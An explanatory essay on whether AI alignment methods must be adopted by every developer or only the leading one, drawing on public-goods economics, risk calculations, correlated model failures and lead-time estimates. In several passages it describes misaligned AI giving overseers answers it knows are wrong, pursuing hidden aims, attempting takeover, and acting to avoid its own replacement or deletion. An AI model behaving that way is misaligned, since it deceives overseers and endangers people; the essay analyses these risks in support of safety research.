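# Alignment methods that every AI developer must adopt, and those that only the leading developer needs

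## The question and the terms it needs

AI alignment is research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what the people who build them intend. Most of this research studies how to train a single system, test it, and identify its goals. But several companies build advanced AI at once, and they do not all train it the same way. Some plans for making AI safe succeed even if only the most advanced company follows them, while others fail unless every company able to build a dangerous system does. Telling the two kinds of plan apart requires looking at a company's competitors as well as its AI system.

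In a hypothetical case, a company finds a new training method that makes its most advanced model do what its developers intend, both in tests and outside them, even as the model grows more capable. Four rivals are a few months behind. They keep using the old method because they have not heard of the new one, do not believe it works, or do not want to pay for it. Is the world safe if only the leading company uses the new method?

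The method alone doesn't settle this. If the four rivals run out of money and their models never become good enough to do serious harm, the answer is yes, at least as far as this danger goes. But they might catch up by summer using the old way of training, which might sometimes yield a capable model with aims of its own. Then any of the four could produce such a model, and the first company's method does nothing to prevent that. If they catch up by summer but switched to the new method in spring, the answer is yes again. The method is the same in all three cases, and improving it, say from almost never failing to never failing, helps only with the first company's model. The first company could also spend the months before summer doing something about the other four, and most of the disagreement in this area is over how much it could do.

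The new training technique is an *alignment method*, a way of training, testing or correcting an AI system so that it pursues what its developers intend. The company that found it is the *leader*, the developer with the most capable system, released or internal. Each of the four rivals is a *follower*, any other developer able to reach the leader's present capability within the period considered. The case as first told is one of *leader-only adoption*, in which the leader uses the method and the followers do not. *Universal adoption* means that every developer able to build a dangerous system uses the method.

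Some methods fall between these two cases. A method's *adoption requirement* is how many developers, and which ones, must use it before it lowers total risk as intended. Which developers use it matters as much as how many do. Adoption by four developers out of five does little to lower total risk if the fifth has the dangerous model, while adoption by one may be enough if that developer can protect the rest. The adoption requirement therefore depends on the circumstances as well as the method. The same method might need one user if the followers are years behind the leader, and five if they are weeks behind.

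The followers and the developers able to build a dangerous system need not be the same group. The leader's capability keeps rising, while the capability needed to cause a given harm stays roughly constant unless society's defences improve. A developer two years behind the leader does not count as a follower over a one-year period, but it may still be able to build a dangerous system if the leader could already do so three years ago.

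### Three questions that get run together

An alignment method raises three separate questions, though people often argue about one as if it settled the others. The first is whether the method works on the model a developer applies it to, which researchers can study with experiments on a single model. The second is whether a developer will actually use it, which depends on cost, belief and competition. The third, the question of the adoption requirement, is whether its use by some developers protects everyone. Researchers cannot answer this with a laboratory result, because the answer depends on models that other people are training.

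Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, has had to separate these questions in its own safety rules. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, has a chapter of recommendations for industry-wide safety and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Version 3.0 introduced the split between what the industry should do and what Anthropic will do, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. One list holds the actions that Anthropic thinks the whole frontier industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risks reliably low. For example, developers whose models pass certain capability thresholds should offer a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic says it will try to advance this list, but it does not promise to follow it alone or unconditionally. Earlier versions of the policy had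 presented some of the same measures as unilateral commitments. A second list holds what Anthropic commits to regardless of what other developers do. A measure's place on the first list reflects who has to carry it out and does not imply doubt about whether it works.

### Misalignment and misuse

A *misaligned* system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. *Misuse* occurs when a person directs a system to do harm. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, distinguish the two by who the adversary is. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people.) In misuse the adversary is the user, for example a hacker who gets a model's help in attacking critical infrastructure. In misalignment it is the AI system, for example one that gives its overseers confident answers it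 knows to be wrong. The paper, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, treats the two separately because they need different remedies. Against misuse, a developer tries to keep bad actors away from dangerous capabilities by guarding the model against theft, vetting users, monitoring requests and training the model to refuse. Against misalignment, it tries to supervise training well enough that the model ends up with the right aims, and to limit the damage if it does not. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second International AI Safety Report, similarly distinguish malicious use from malfunctions, and class loss of control over AI systems as a malfunction.

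Solving misalignment does not solve misuse, and may make it worse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) use a common definition, on which an aligned system tries to do what its designers or users want. Such a system will work towards something terrible if those people want it to, whereas a would-be dictator cannot count on a badly misaligned system to carry out orders. They argue that alignment could in principle advance without increasing the risk of misuse, but that many current techniques plausibly increase it. Their argument concerns hypothetical AI that surpasses people in virtually every cognitive capacity. For present systems, they suggest only that the same tradeoff might exist in a milder form.

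The adoption requirement can differ between misuse and misalignment, partly because people who misuse models can choose which model to use. Someone who wants help with an attack can go to the least guarded model that is capable enough, so a leader whose own model refuses may only send that person elsewhere. With misalignment, each developer's system has its own chance of going wrong. Since nobody seeks out a misaligned model, the leader's method removes the leader's share of the risk instead of shifting it to another developer.

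Serious misuse may also become possible at a lower level of capability than takeover by a misaligned system. The takeover that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung fear requires AI strong enough to dominate humanity, which few developers, perhaps only one, would have at first. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards, after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This doesn't prove that the models would have helped, but if models of that generation were close to being dangerous in this way, models from developers well behind today's leader could be too. A safeguard against this kind of misuse would then need many more users than a method against takeover.

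The leading developer might also misuse its own model. Shah and colleagues define misuse as harm against the developer's wishes, which excludes this case. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung include it, and worry about it most where one group has a monopoly, or nearly one, on aligned AGI. Leader-only adoption would deal with the leader's own misalignment problem, but it would also leave the leader alone with an obedient and very powerful system, the position from which misuse would be hardest to resist.

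Some harms fit neither category, because no alignment method deals with them on its own, whoever adopts it. Shah and colleagues class these separately as structural risks, which arise among many people, organisations or AI systems, with no single one at fault. Changing one system's alignment would not have prevented them.

### Two positions

People who agree on how good an alignment method is can still disagree on whether it is enough for only the leading developer to use it, because they differ over how long a lead lasts and what the leader can do with that lead.

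One view is that the leader can use its head start to protect everyone. The leader reaches each dangerous level of capability first. Until another developer gets there, the leader's system is the only one that can do harm on that scale, so a method that only the leader uses covers all of that danger. The leader can use its *lead time*, the calendar time a follower needs to reach the capability the leader has now, to make its system trustworthy. That system might then help align more capable successors, strengthen defences, or develop an alignment method easy enough for the followers to adopt. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes a version of this as Plan C. A leading company uses a lead of two to nine months to work on misalignment and aims for a fast *handoff*, the point at which a developer lets AI systems run most of the work of building and aligning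 their successors. The handoff may well be "janky". Plan C assumes less political will than Plan A, which has strong international cooperation and ten years for the work, or Plan B, in which the US government secures one to three years. Plan C depends on the followers staying behind and the leader using its lead time well, but it does not require the followers to be careful.

The opposing view is that one careless developer is enough for catastrophe. If four developers are scrupulous and the fifth is not, the fifth one's system can still do the damage. A lead ends, usually within months, and the leader's good conduct will not have changed the followers' models. The leader would have to persuade the followers, stop them, or build defences that hold against whatever they produce, and it might not manage any of these. More developers reach the dangerous level over time, so more of them must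 behave well. Pressure from the followers may also lead the leader to cut short its own safety work to stay ahead. Shah and colleagues, whose paper is mainly a technical programme for one company, call technical solutions only half of the picture and want broader consensus on standards to prevent a race to the bottom on safety. The same reasoning applies to misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that each additional person who can use an AGI is another person who might turn it against everyone else to gain power over them. On this view, a method that only the leader uses gains some time, but safety has to come from all the developers or from something that binds them.

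### Who the capable developers are in late 2026

The invented case had five developers, but the real number depends on what one counts. In a Fortune commentary, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All three sell access to their best models but don't release the trained parameters, or weights. Meta, xAI, Amazon and Nvidia also build models in the US. Gul counts dozens of firms in China with competitive models, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu. China is also a major source of *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

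Artificial Analysis (2026) tests models and combines nine evaluations into one index, which gives a rough idea of how far apart developers are. These were six developers' best scores on 27 October.

| Developer | Model | Score | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | closed |
| OpenAI (US) | GPT-6 Astra | 57 | closed |
| Google (US) | Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | closed |
| Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | not yet released |
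| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32 | released |
| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.3 | 32 | released |

A month later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had taken the lead with 65, while the best Chinese model, still Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic passed a newer Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, to take the lead.

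Other measures put other companies first in the same month. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance. On Arena, where users vote between models without knowing which is which, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first and Claude Fable 5.2 seventh in the week of 16 to 22 November. The best Chinese model came 22nd, though only 39 points behind Gemini's 1527. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), which published the ranking, notes that votes reflect users' preferences and not tested ability. Still, with a different company first on each of the three measures, it is hard to say who "the leader" is in November 2026. Public rankings also cover only models that outsiders can use, while the definition of a leader includes internal ones. A plan that requires only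 the leader to use a method would, in practice, have to be ready at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at least.

US developers mostly keep their model weights closed and Chinese developers mostly release theirs, but there are many exceptions. Tom's Hardware notes that Alibaba offers its larger Qwen 4 model only as a paid service with closed weights, while Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, has an open-weight model, Inkling 2 Mini, that matches one of Alibaba's smaller open models on the Artificial Analysis index. Google also publishes the weights of its Gemma models, the latest of which came out in April.

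Gul's "dozens" are developers whose models are competitive in some way, which can mean in video generation or in popularity with customers. The October scores suggest that far fewer are close to the leader in general ability. How many of them count as followers depends on the period. Over three months, the followers are probably just the other top US companies. Over a year, they plausibly include Z.ai, since Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that its GLM-5.3 performs about as well on cyber tasks as closed models did six to seven months earlier. Over several years, they have to include companies that nobody is watching yet. Competitive models already come from unlikely companies such as Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company that released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026 and, according to Gul, trained it entirely on Chinese chips.

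## How total risk depends on the least careful and the most capable developer

When several developers can build dangerous systems, the value of one developer's care depends on how their separate risks combine. Economists faced the same problem with *public goods*, which benefit people whether or not they helped to provide them. A flood barrier, for example, protects even a household that paid nothing towards it. The problem is to work out how people's different contributions to a public good determine how much of it they all get.

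### Sums, weakest links and best shots

Jack Hirshleifer, an American economist, argued in 1983 that for some goods only the smallest or the largest contribution counts, whereas economists had long assumed that contributions add up. A collection for a colleague's leaving present is a *summation good*, since its size is the sum of what people put in. A convoy is a *weakest-link good*, because it sails at the speed of its slowest ship. A search party is a *best-shot good*, because only one searcher has to find the missing child.

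Many goods lie in between. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1985), a short correction to the original article, covers some of them by ranking the contributions from smallest to largest and giving each a weight before adding them up. Giving every contribution a weight of one produces an ordinary sum, while giving the smallest a weight of one and the rest zero produces a weakest link. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes 2007) calls the milder versions "weaker link" and "better shot".

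The kind of good also determines whether a larger group is safer. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian analyzes systems, such as computer networks, whose reliability depends on several people's effort. With a summation good, the person who finds effort easiest does the work and the others free-ride. With a weakest-link good, the person who finds effort hardest sets the level, because nobody gains by doing more than that person does. A larger group is more likely to include people at both extremes, so adding people makes a summation good more reliable and a weakest-link good less reliable.

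*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer) found that free riding was lowest with weakest-link goods and highest with best-shot goods, as theory predicts, since someone who slacks on a weakest-link good directly loses by it. This is only mildly encouraging for AI, because the theory assumes that people hold back to save effort, whereas an AI developer that skimps on safety may also overtake a rival. In the model in *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025), the most reckless competitor alone determines how much caution all the competitors can sustain.

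### Which kind of good AI safety is

AI safety has parts of all three kinds. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each. Common standards for assessing safety need contributions from many parties, much as the rules against ozone-destroying chemicals did. Basic monitoring is a weakest link, since unsafe development in one country can endanger every other, as an unnoticed disease outbreak can. A breakthrough in formal verification (proving mathematically that a program behaves as specified) would be a best shot, because once one team finds it, everybody can use it.

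That last example is about discovering a method. Once one laboratory has found and published an alignment method, nobody else needs to find it again, but each developer still has to use it on its own models. Its use could be any of the three kinds:

- It is a summation good if every developer's system has a separate chance of going wrong and each adopter removes some of the total.
- It is a weakest-link good if the least careful developer sets the total by itself. AI Safety Fundamentals' *Global vulnerability* describes this possibility, in which a harmful decision by a single actor, even one with good intentions, may be enough for catastrophe.
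- It is a best-shot good if one developer with an aligned and very capable system can protect everyone else.

Two economic models from autumn 2026 make different assumptions about how developers' risks combine. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that a catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all of them and that the laboratories' hazards add up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that only the more capable of two firms creates risk. In this model, danger begins when that firm's capability passes a safety threshold, which represents factors such as the state of alignment research, and grows as capability rises further above it. A firm that is behind adds no danger until it catches up. If this is right, the main concern for now is the leader's conduct. Both models were built to study racing, and neither provides evidence on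 how real risks combine.

### Five developers and one method

Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period, and an alignment method cuts that chance to 1% for each developer that uses it. These numbers are invented. Assume for now that the failures are independent.

If developer *i* has a chance *p*ᵢ of causing a catastrophe, it has a chance 1 − *p*ᵢ of not causing one. With independent failures, multiplying these gives the chance that nobody causes one, so

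total risk = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)(1 − *p*₅).

If nobody uses the method, total risk is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If only the leader uses it, total risk is 1 − 0.99 × 0.9⁴, or 35%. If all five use it, total risk is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%.

The leader has cut its own risk by nine tenths but total risk by only about a seventh. A better method would hardly help, because even a perfect one would leave total risk at 34% if only the leader used it.

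Still, every adopter reduces the total risk. Each one multiplies the chance of getting through safely by 1.1, whether it is the first or the fifth. If four of the five developers adopt, the total risk is 13.5%, compared with 41% if none do. The total depends mostly on one careless developer only if that developer is far more dangerous than the rest. If the holdout's own risk were 50% and the other four had 1% each, the total would be 52%, and eliminating the risk from the other four would only lower it to 50%.

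Gan's model has the same structure in continuous time. It adds up the hazards of all the laboratories to get *H*, then converts *H* into a probability of catastrophe, 1 − e^(−*H*). In its main illustration, three laboratories racing at full speed together have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. Gan takes this figure from a scenario and does not present it as an estimate. If one laboratory eliminated its share of the hazard and the other two kept racing at full speed, the formula would still give about 60%.

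These figures assume that the leader does nothing to reduce the followers' risk. Suppose instead that the leader's success cuts each follower's risk from 10% to 2%, for instance because the leader has strengthened the world's defences, even though the followers still haven't adopted the method. Total risk is then 1 − 0.99 × 0.98⁴, or 8.7%, which is not far from the risk under universal adoption.

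Going from no adoption to protected leader-only adoption lowers total risk by 32 percentage points. Making the leader's own system safer accounts for 6 of them, and protecting the world from the followers' systems accounts for the other 26. If the protection only halves each follower's chance, to 5%, the total is 19%. If full protection starts only halfway through the period, the total is 23%. A plan that relies on leader-only adoption therefore depends mostly on protecting people from other developers' systems, and an alignment method is only its first step.

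### When systems fail together

Independence is a strong assumption. At the opposite extreme, all untreated systems fail together or not at all, so the total risk with no adoption is 10%, the same as for a single developer. If only the leader adopts the method, the total is still 10%, because the four followers fail in the same cases as before. The total falls to 1% only when the last developer adopts, provided that treated systems also fail together, so in this case AI safety is a weakest-link good.

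| Who uses the method | Independent failures | Failures all together |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 41% | 10% |
| Leader only | 35% | 10% |
| Four of the five | 13.5% | 10% |
| All five | 4.9% | 1% |
| Leader only, followers' chance cut to 2% | 8.7% | 2% |

The right-hand column assumes that the leader's remaining 1% risk falls within the cases in which the followers fail anyway. If the new method instead fails independently, leader-only adoption without protection gives a total risk of 10.9%, slightly worse than no adoption. The truth probably lies between the columns. Suppose a common flaw has a 5% chance of simultaneously ruining every system built without the new method, and each developer's separate problems bring its own risk to 10%. Total risk is then 27.5% if no one adopts the method and 24.2% if the leader adopts it and keeps only a separate 1% risk.

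Which column is closer to reality depends partly on what the 10% means. Each of the five developers might face a separate 10% chance of failure, as if each rolled its own die. Or the 10% might reflect uncertainty about a single fact, such as whether ordinary training gives very capable models hidden aims, in which case either all the developers who train that way have the problem or none do. Much of the present uncertainty about misalignment seems to be of this second kind, which is a reason to expect failures to be correlated.

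Developers also train on much the same public internet data, and some build on copies of the same open-weight model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a "component sharing hypothesis", which holds that harm becomes more systematic when many organisations use the same underlying model or models trained on the same data. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), the hypothesis is that models with the same components are more likely to have correlated outputs. A flaw in a shared component could therefore appear in several companies' systems at once.

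Some evidence suggests that today's models fail alike. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, gave 38 models the questions from ten benchmarks and counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer. They corrected for chance, so a score of zero means two models agreed no more often than chance predicts. They also measured how similar the models' writing was on other prompts, using the space a file-compression program saved when it compressed two models' answers together. The pairs with the most similar writing scored 0.167 for shared errors, and the pairs with the least similar writing scored 0.086. So diversity helps, but even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance predicts, and having different makers did not guarantee that two models would err differently.

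*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports much stronger correlations, between 0.74 and 0.82, among the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It suggests overlapping training data, similar training from human feedback and similar architecture as causes. However, part of this correlation comes from measuring error as the difference between a model's forecast and the outcome. The outcome is the same for all three models, so even forecasters with nothing in common would all miss badly on a surprising event.

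*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that any claim that two models agree "too much" depends on the baseline, since they may agree often only because both get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong. Tieman and Markou's correction accounts for how tempting a question's wrong answers are, but it seems to use each model's average error rate, so some of the shared errors they found may just reflect hard questions.

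More importantly, these studies measure wrong answers to test questions. Two models may make the same mistakes in physics without sharing a tendency to pursue the wrong goals. The results make it unlikely that models' failures are fully independent, but they don't show how strongly alignment failures would be correlated. Research on the collective safety of many AI systems, including correlated failures, is also scarce. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of work that connects AI safety with AI ethics, found only six papers on the subject.

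Correlation could weaken protection too. If the leader uses its own AI to look for dangerous behaviour in other developers' systems, and that AI has the same blind spots as those systems, the check will fail in the cases where people need it most. The 2% in the last row of the table is based on the assumption that this does not happen.

### Shared responsibility and the leader's part in it

Every developer adds to the total risk, and Blomquist and colleagues see some merit and some danger in calling safety everyone's responsibility. Treating AI safety as a global public good helps explain why companies spend too little on it, since each company pays for its own safety work while everyone benefits. It also gives governments a reason to cooperate. But people now often hold the leading developers and states responsible for AI safety, which gives those few a clear moral reason to act, and talk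 of shared responsibility could weaken that reason. Blomquist and colleagues want broad cooperation that does not reduce the accountability of the developers and states with the most power over AI.

A powerful actor might provide safety for everyone. The economist Mancur Olson used the term "privileged group" for actors with enough resources, and enough to gain, to supply a public good whatever others contribute. The clearest case is deflecting an asteroid. Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods* argues that a single country would find it worthwhile to do this alone. A review of Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* is less confident, because leaders would rather that another capable country paid. Among rivals, according to Blomquist and colleagues, a great power that sets safety standards on its own may benefit the world but may also provoke more racing, which would undo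 some of the good.

The paper offers a research agenda rather than a rule for dividing up duties, but it recommends matching the remedy to the problem. Negotiating an international agreement may waste time if single organisations can carry out a safety measure effectively by themselves, while concentrating on individual firms wastes time if the measure cannot work without international coordination. Policymakers should therefore know a measure's adoption requirement before they decide whom to lobby.

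The five-developer example suggests one way to combine the two kinds of responsibility. Each developer is responsible for its own *p*ᵢ, and the leader may also be able to lower everyone else's. In the example, doing so reduces total risk more than four times as much as the care the leader takes with its own system. If the leader only aligned its own model, it would have done its share as one developer of five, but total risk would still be 35%.

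### Whether a weak follower can still cause a catastrophe

The example may exaggerate the danger from followers. If stronger aligned systems already exist, they might be able to stop a follower's misaligned system. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, makes a bolder version of this argument in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a reply to a well-known scenario in which AI wipes out humanity. He writes that if the strongest AI could turn the world's forests and fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest could fit our buildings with sensors, lamps and filters by then. If a second-best AI could protect people from the best one, then an aligned AI that is the best should more easily protect them from a weaker one.

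A similar objection exists in the economics of weakest links. Hirshleifer's main example was Anarchia, a low-lying island where each resident builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast and the sea comes in over the lowest one. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, points out that a careful resident can also build a dyke along the boundary with a careless neighbour and stay dry whatever the neighbour does. On a square island divided between two people, this means building three lengths of dyke instead of two. If the neighbour then builds too, they will have built five lengths between them, when four would have been enough if they had worked together. So the weakest link need not determine everyone's safety, but getting round it costs more. The inner dyke also protects only the careful resident's land, whereas a leading AI developer would have to protect everyone.

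The strength of the objection depends on the kind of catastrophe. A weaker system trying to take over the world should usually lose to stronger systems that are trying to stop it. Causing mass death may not require beating stronger systems. However good the leader's system is, a weaker system needs about the same skill to help make and release a dangerous pathogen until someone uses the better system to build defences everywhere that matters. Buterin's filters would do some good, but only once people had installed them.

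Even very capable defenders might fail. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, expects good AGIs to fail in many scenarios, because attack can be easier than defence, people may not trust the good systems enough to let them act, and resources are limited. The post *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* adds that the people who direct an aligned system have to obey the law and may have no right to break into another company's computers, even to stop a dangerous model there.

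A weak misaligned system might also act when its chances are poor. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that a system that expects its developer to replace or delete it soon may prefer a small chance of success to none. A weak system might also misjudge its strength, or have some goal short of taking over the world. Most such attempts would presumably fail if stronger aligned systems were defending against them, but a failed attempt can still kill a great many people. The objection is a good reason to set a follower's *p*ᵢ below the leader's for takeover, but not to set it to zero, and it is weakest for harms that need only a fixed level of skill.

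## Lead time: what it is, how long it lasts and how it is spent

A leader needs time to protect everyone, and how much it has depends on its lead time. In the five-developer example, protection that started late left much more risk than protection that worked from the start.

### Time, scores, products and chips

Lead time is measured in months or years, but people often use "lead" more loosely. A news report that one company is ahead usually means that its model has the highest benchmark score of those on sale. Converting a lead in score to lead time requires knowing how fast the follower is improving. If the leader is *G* points ahead and the follower gains *f* points a month, the lead time is *G*/*f* months.

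Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, scores 153.2, while the top model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, scores 161.3. If Alibaba also gains 14 points a year, it would need about seven months to match GPT-5.5 Pro's score.

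Most published figures are instead backward-looking, measuring how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.4 points in November 2025, so by this measure Alibaba was six months behind in May. *How far behind are open models?* explains that the forward-looking question, when the follower will reach the leader's present level, is often more interesting, but that only the backward-looking one can be answered today. The two answers are the same if the follower's future pace matches the leader's past pace. A leader deciding how long it can slow down needs the forward-looking answer and has to guess it.

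Converting points to months is rough even for past gaps. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points and four months, but at a rate of 14 points a year, 8 points would take nearly seven months. This is probably because the frontier moves in jumps, and a big jump by the leader immediately adds many points to the gap but hardly any months.

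The overall leader may also be behind in the skill that matters most. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first overall in September 2026, with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, by 167 to 164. If the danger comes from AI that can build better AI, the software engineering score may be the better measure of who leads.

Computing power goes into making a model, but it is a poor measure of how good the model is. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. A follower that buys half as much as the leader, and whose purchases grow with the market, will therefore be buying the leader's present amount in about nine months. It might match the leader's model sooner if it uses its chips well, or much later if it uses them badly or needs most of them to serve customers.

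### Burning a lead

A leading developer can use its lead time for safety by slowing its capability work. Joe Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, calls this "burning a lead". It is a form of individual restraint, which one developer can practise alone. In collective restraint, several developers slow down because of an agreement, a regulation or some other interaction between them.

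Burning a lead means slowing down without falling behind. A developer can also drop out of the race, slowing or stopping even though others will overtake it. It can then put more of its resources into safety research and publish the results, but the developers still in the race keep creating the risk it wanted to avoid.

A cautious company can burn its lead without anyone else's permission or cooperation. Carlsmith adds that individual restraint is less likely to centralise power over AI than arrangements that make everyone slow down. But the company gets only as much time as its lead allows, and if every company races to gain a lead to burn later, none may end up with much of a lead.

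Suppose the leader is six months ahead and the followers keep improving at the leader's normal pace. If the leader stops all capability work, the followers catch up in six months. If it works at half speed, the gap closes half as fast, so the lead lasts twelve months and the leader still makes six months' worth of normal progress in that time. In general, if the leader works at a fraction *s* of its normal speed, a lead of *L* months lasts *L*/(1 − *s*) months.

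| Leader's speed | Lead lasts | Capability gained, in months of normal progress | Extra time for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pause | 6 months | 0 | 6 months |
| Half speed | 12 months | 6 | 6 months |
| Three-quarter speed | 24 months | 18 | 6 months |

Half speed gives the leader the same amount of extra time as a pause, as the last column shows, although it looks better in the earlier columns. The leader takes twelve months to make progress that would normally take six, so it gains six months. Slowing down by a different amount changes when the extra time comes, but not how much there is.

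A leader that pauses spends all six months at one level of capability. This makes sense if it knows which level is dangerous, or if its models have just become good enough to do much of the safety research. Developing at half speed spreads the extra time over many levels, which suits a leader that doesn't know at which level problems will start. Either way, a leader that spends its whole lead making its own model safe has no time left to protect the world from the followers. If that protection takes two months, the leader has only four for its own model.

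AI that speeds up research can shorten the time a given lead in capability lasts. If it triples the followers' pace, they cover six months of ordinary progress in two, so the leader has a third of the time. The leader's safety research may speed up too. If it also triples in speed, the leader can do six months' worth in those two months. If it only doubles, perhaps because people still have to check the results, the leader can do four months' worth.

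A lead lasts longer if the followers also slow down. If the leader pauses and they go at half speed, a six-month lead lasts a year. Carlsmith argues that pressing on isn't always in the followers' interest, even though it gives them a chance to overtake. He imagines two countries, each of which thinks that human extinction is 50% likely if it builds superintelligence first, 60% likely if the other does, and 10% likely if neither rushes. A country that expects the other to rush has reason to rush as well, because getting there first lowers the risk from 60% to 50% and gives it more say over the future. But if it expects the other to hold back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%.

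So each country might prefer to go slowly if the other does. Carlsmith's example shows why it can be a mistake to assume that a rival will never slow down, since both sides will rush if both assume it. He doesn't claim that the real incentives favour restraint, and a country that doesn't believe in the danger will rush whatever the other does.

### How much time the plans assume

Greenblatt's five plans differ in how much political will they need and how much time they leave for safety work. In the third, Plan C, the leading company uses up its own lead to do this work.

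| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About ten years |
| B | The US government, which secures a lead | One to three years |
| C | The leading company | Two to nine months |
| D | A small team inside the company | Almost none |
| E | Almost nobody | None |

In Plan D, the small team has limited computing power and tries to get useful safety research out of the company's models and prepare for a plausibly safe handoff. Plan E has hardly any dedicated safety effort, so the main task is to increase political will. The company in Plan D may be just as far ahead as the company in Plan C, but it lacks the willingness to slow down, and without that a long lead does little for safety.

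According to an AI-generated abstract of the post, Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These figures are one person's judgments, and they don't measure how much a month of lead time reduces the risk, because Plan A also has far more people, money and government attention than Plan E. He concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D, which depend heavily on the leaders and staff of AI companies.

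Plan A's ten years would come from an agreed slowdown, since no company is likely to be ten years ahead of its closest rival. A six-month gap would take ten years to close if everyone agreed to work at a twentieth of normal speed. *AI 2040* describes a scenario with a slowdown of about this length. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, the US and China strike a verified deal that delays superintelligence until 2040 and spend a cautious decade on alignment and on spreading the technology's power widely. Plan A relies on collective restraint and Plan C on individual restraint. Plan B lies between them, since one government acts but rival countries need not agree.

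Other work on a leading company's head start uses figures similar to Plan C's. In *AI 2027*, the earlier scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, the fictional American leader is three to nine months ahead of its competitors. A 2026 alignment roadmap published alongside *AI 2040* allows for one to twelve months. One of the scenario's authors confirms, in a discussion of *AI 2040*, that the roadmap assumes Plan C and much less lead time than Plan A. All three ranges include six months, but they are assumptions about a future race, and a leader with one month could do far less than one with nine.

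### How long leads have lasted

Epoch AI looked at which released model had the highest score on its index at each point after March 2023. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 leading models up to June 2026. Their median time at the top was about seven weeks, a little less than the two months at the bottom of Plan C's range.

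A model usually leads for seven weeks, but a company can lead for longer. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead "changed hands" 17 times, but sometimes the new leader came from the same company as the old one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and was followed by OpenAI's o1, which led for 98, so the company stayed on top for more than six months. OpenAI also led from 10 June 2025 until at least 7 October, with o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro in succession.

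Time at the top can also overstate lead time, because a follower may catch up without going ahead. GPT-5.5 Pro took first place on 23 April 2026 and still held it when Epoch's data ended. But for practical purposes, Anthropic caught up 47 days later, when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 points, 0.3 fewer than GPT-5.5 Pro, a gap of about a week of progress at the usual rate. Its score also falls within Epoch's uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 Pro, which runs from 158.4 to 170.3.

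Epoch counts any increase in score as a change of leader and says that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. It also recalculates old scores as it adds models and benchmarks. The ranking is therefore a rough guide to who was ahead in a given week, but better evidence that the top companies have usually been close.

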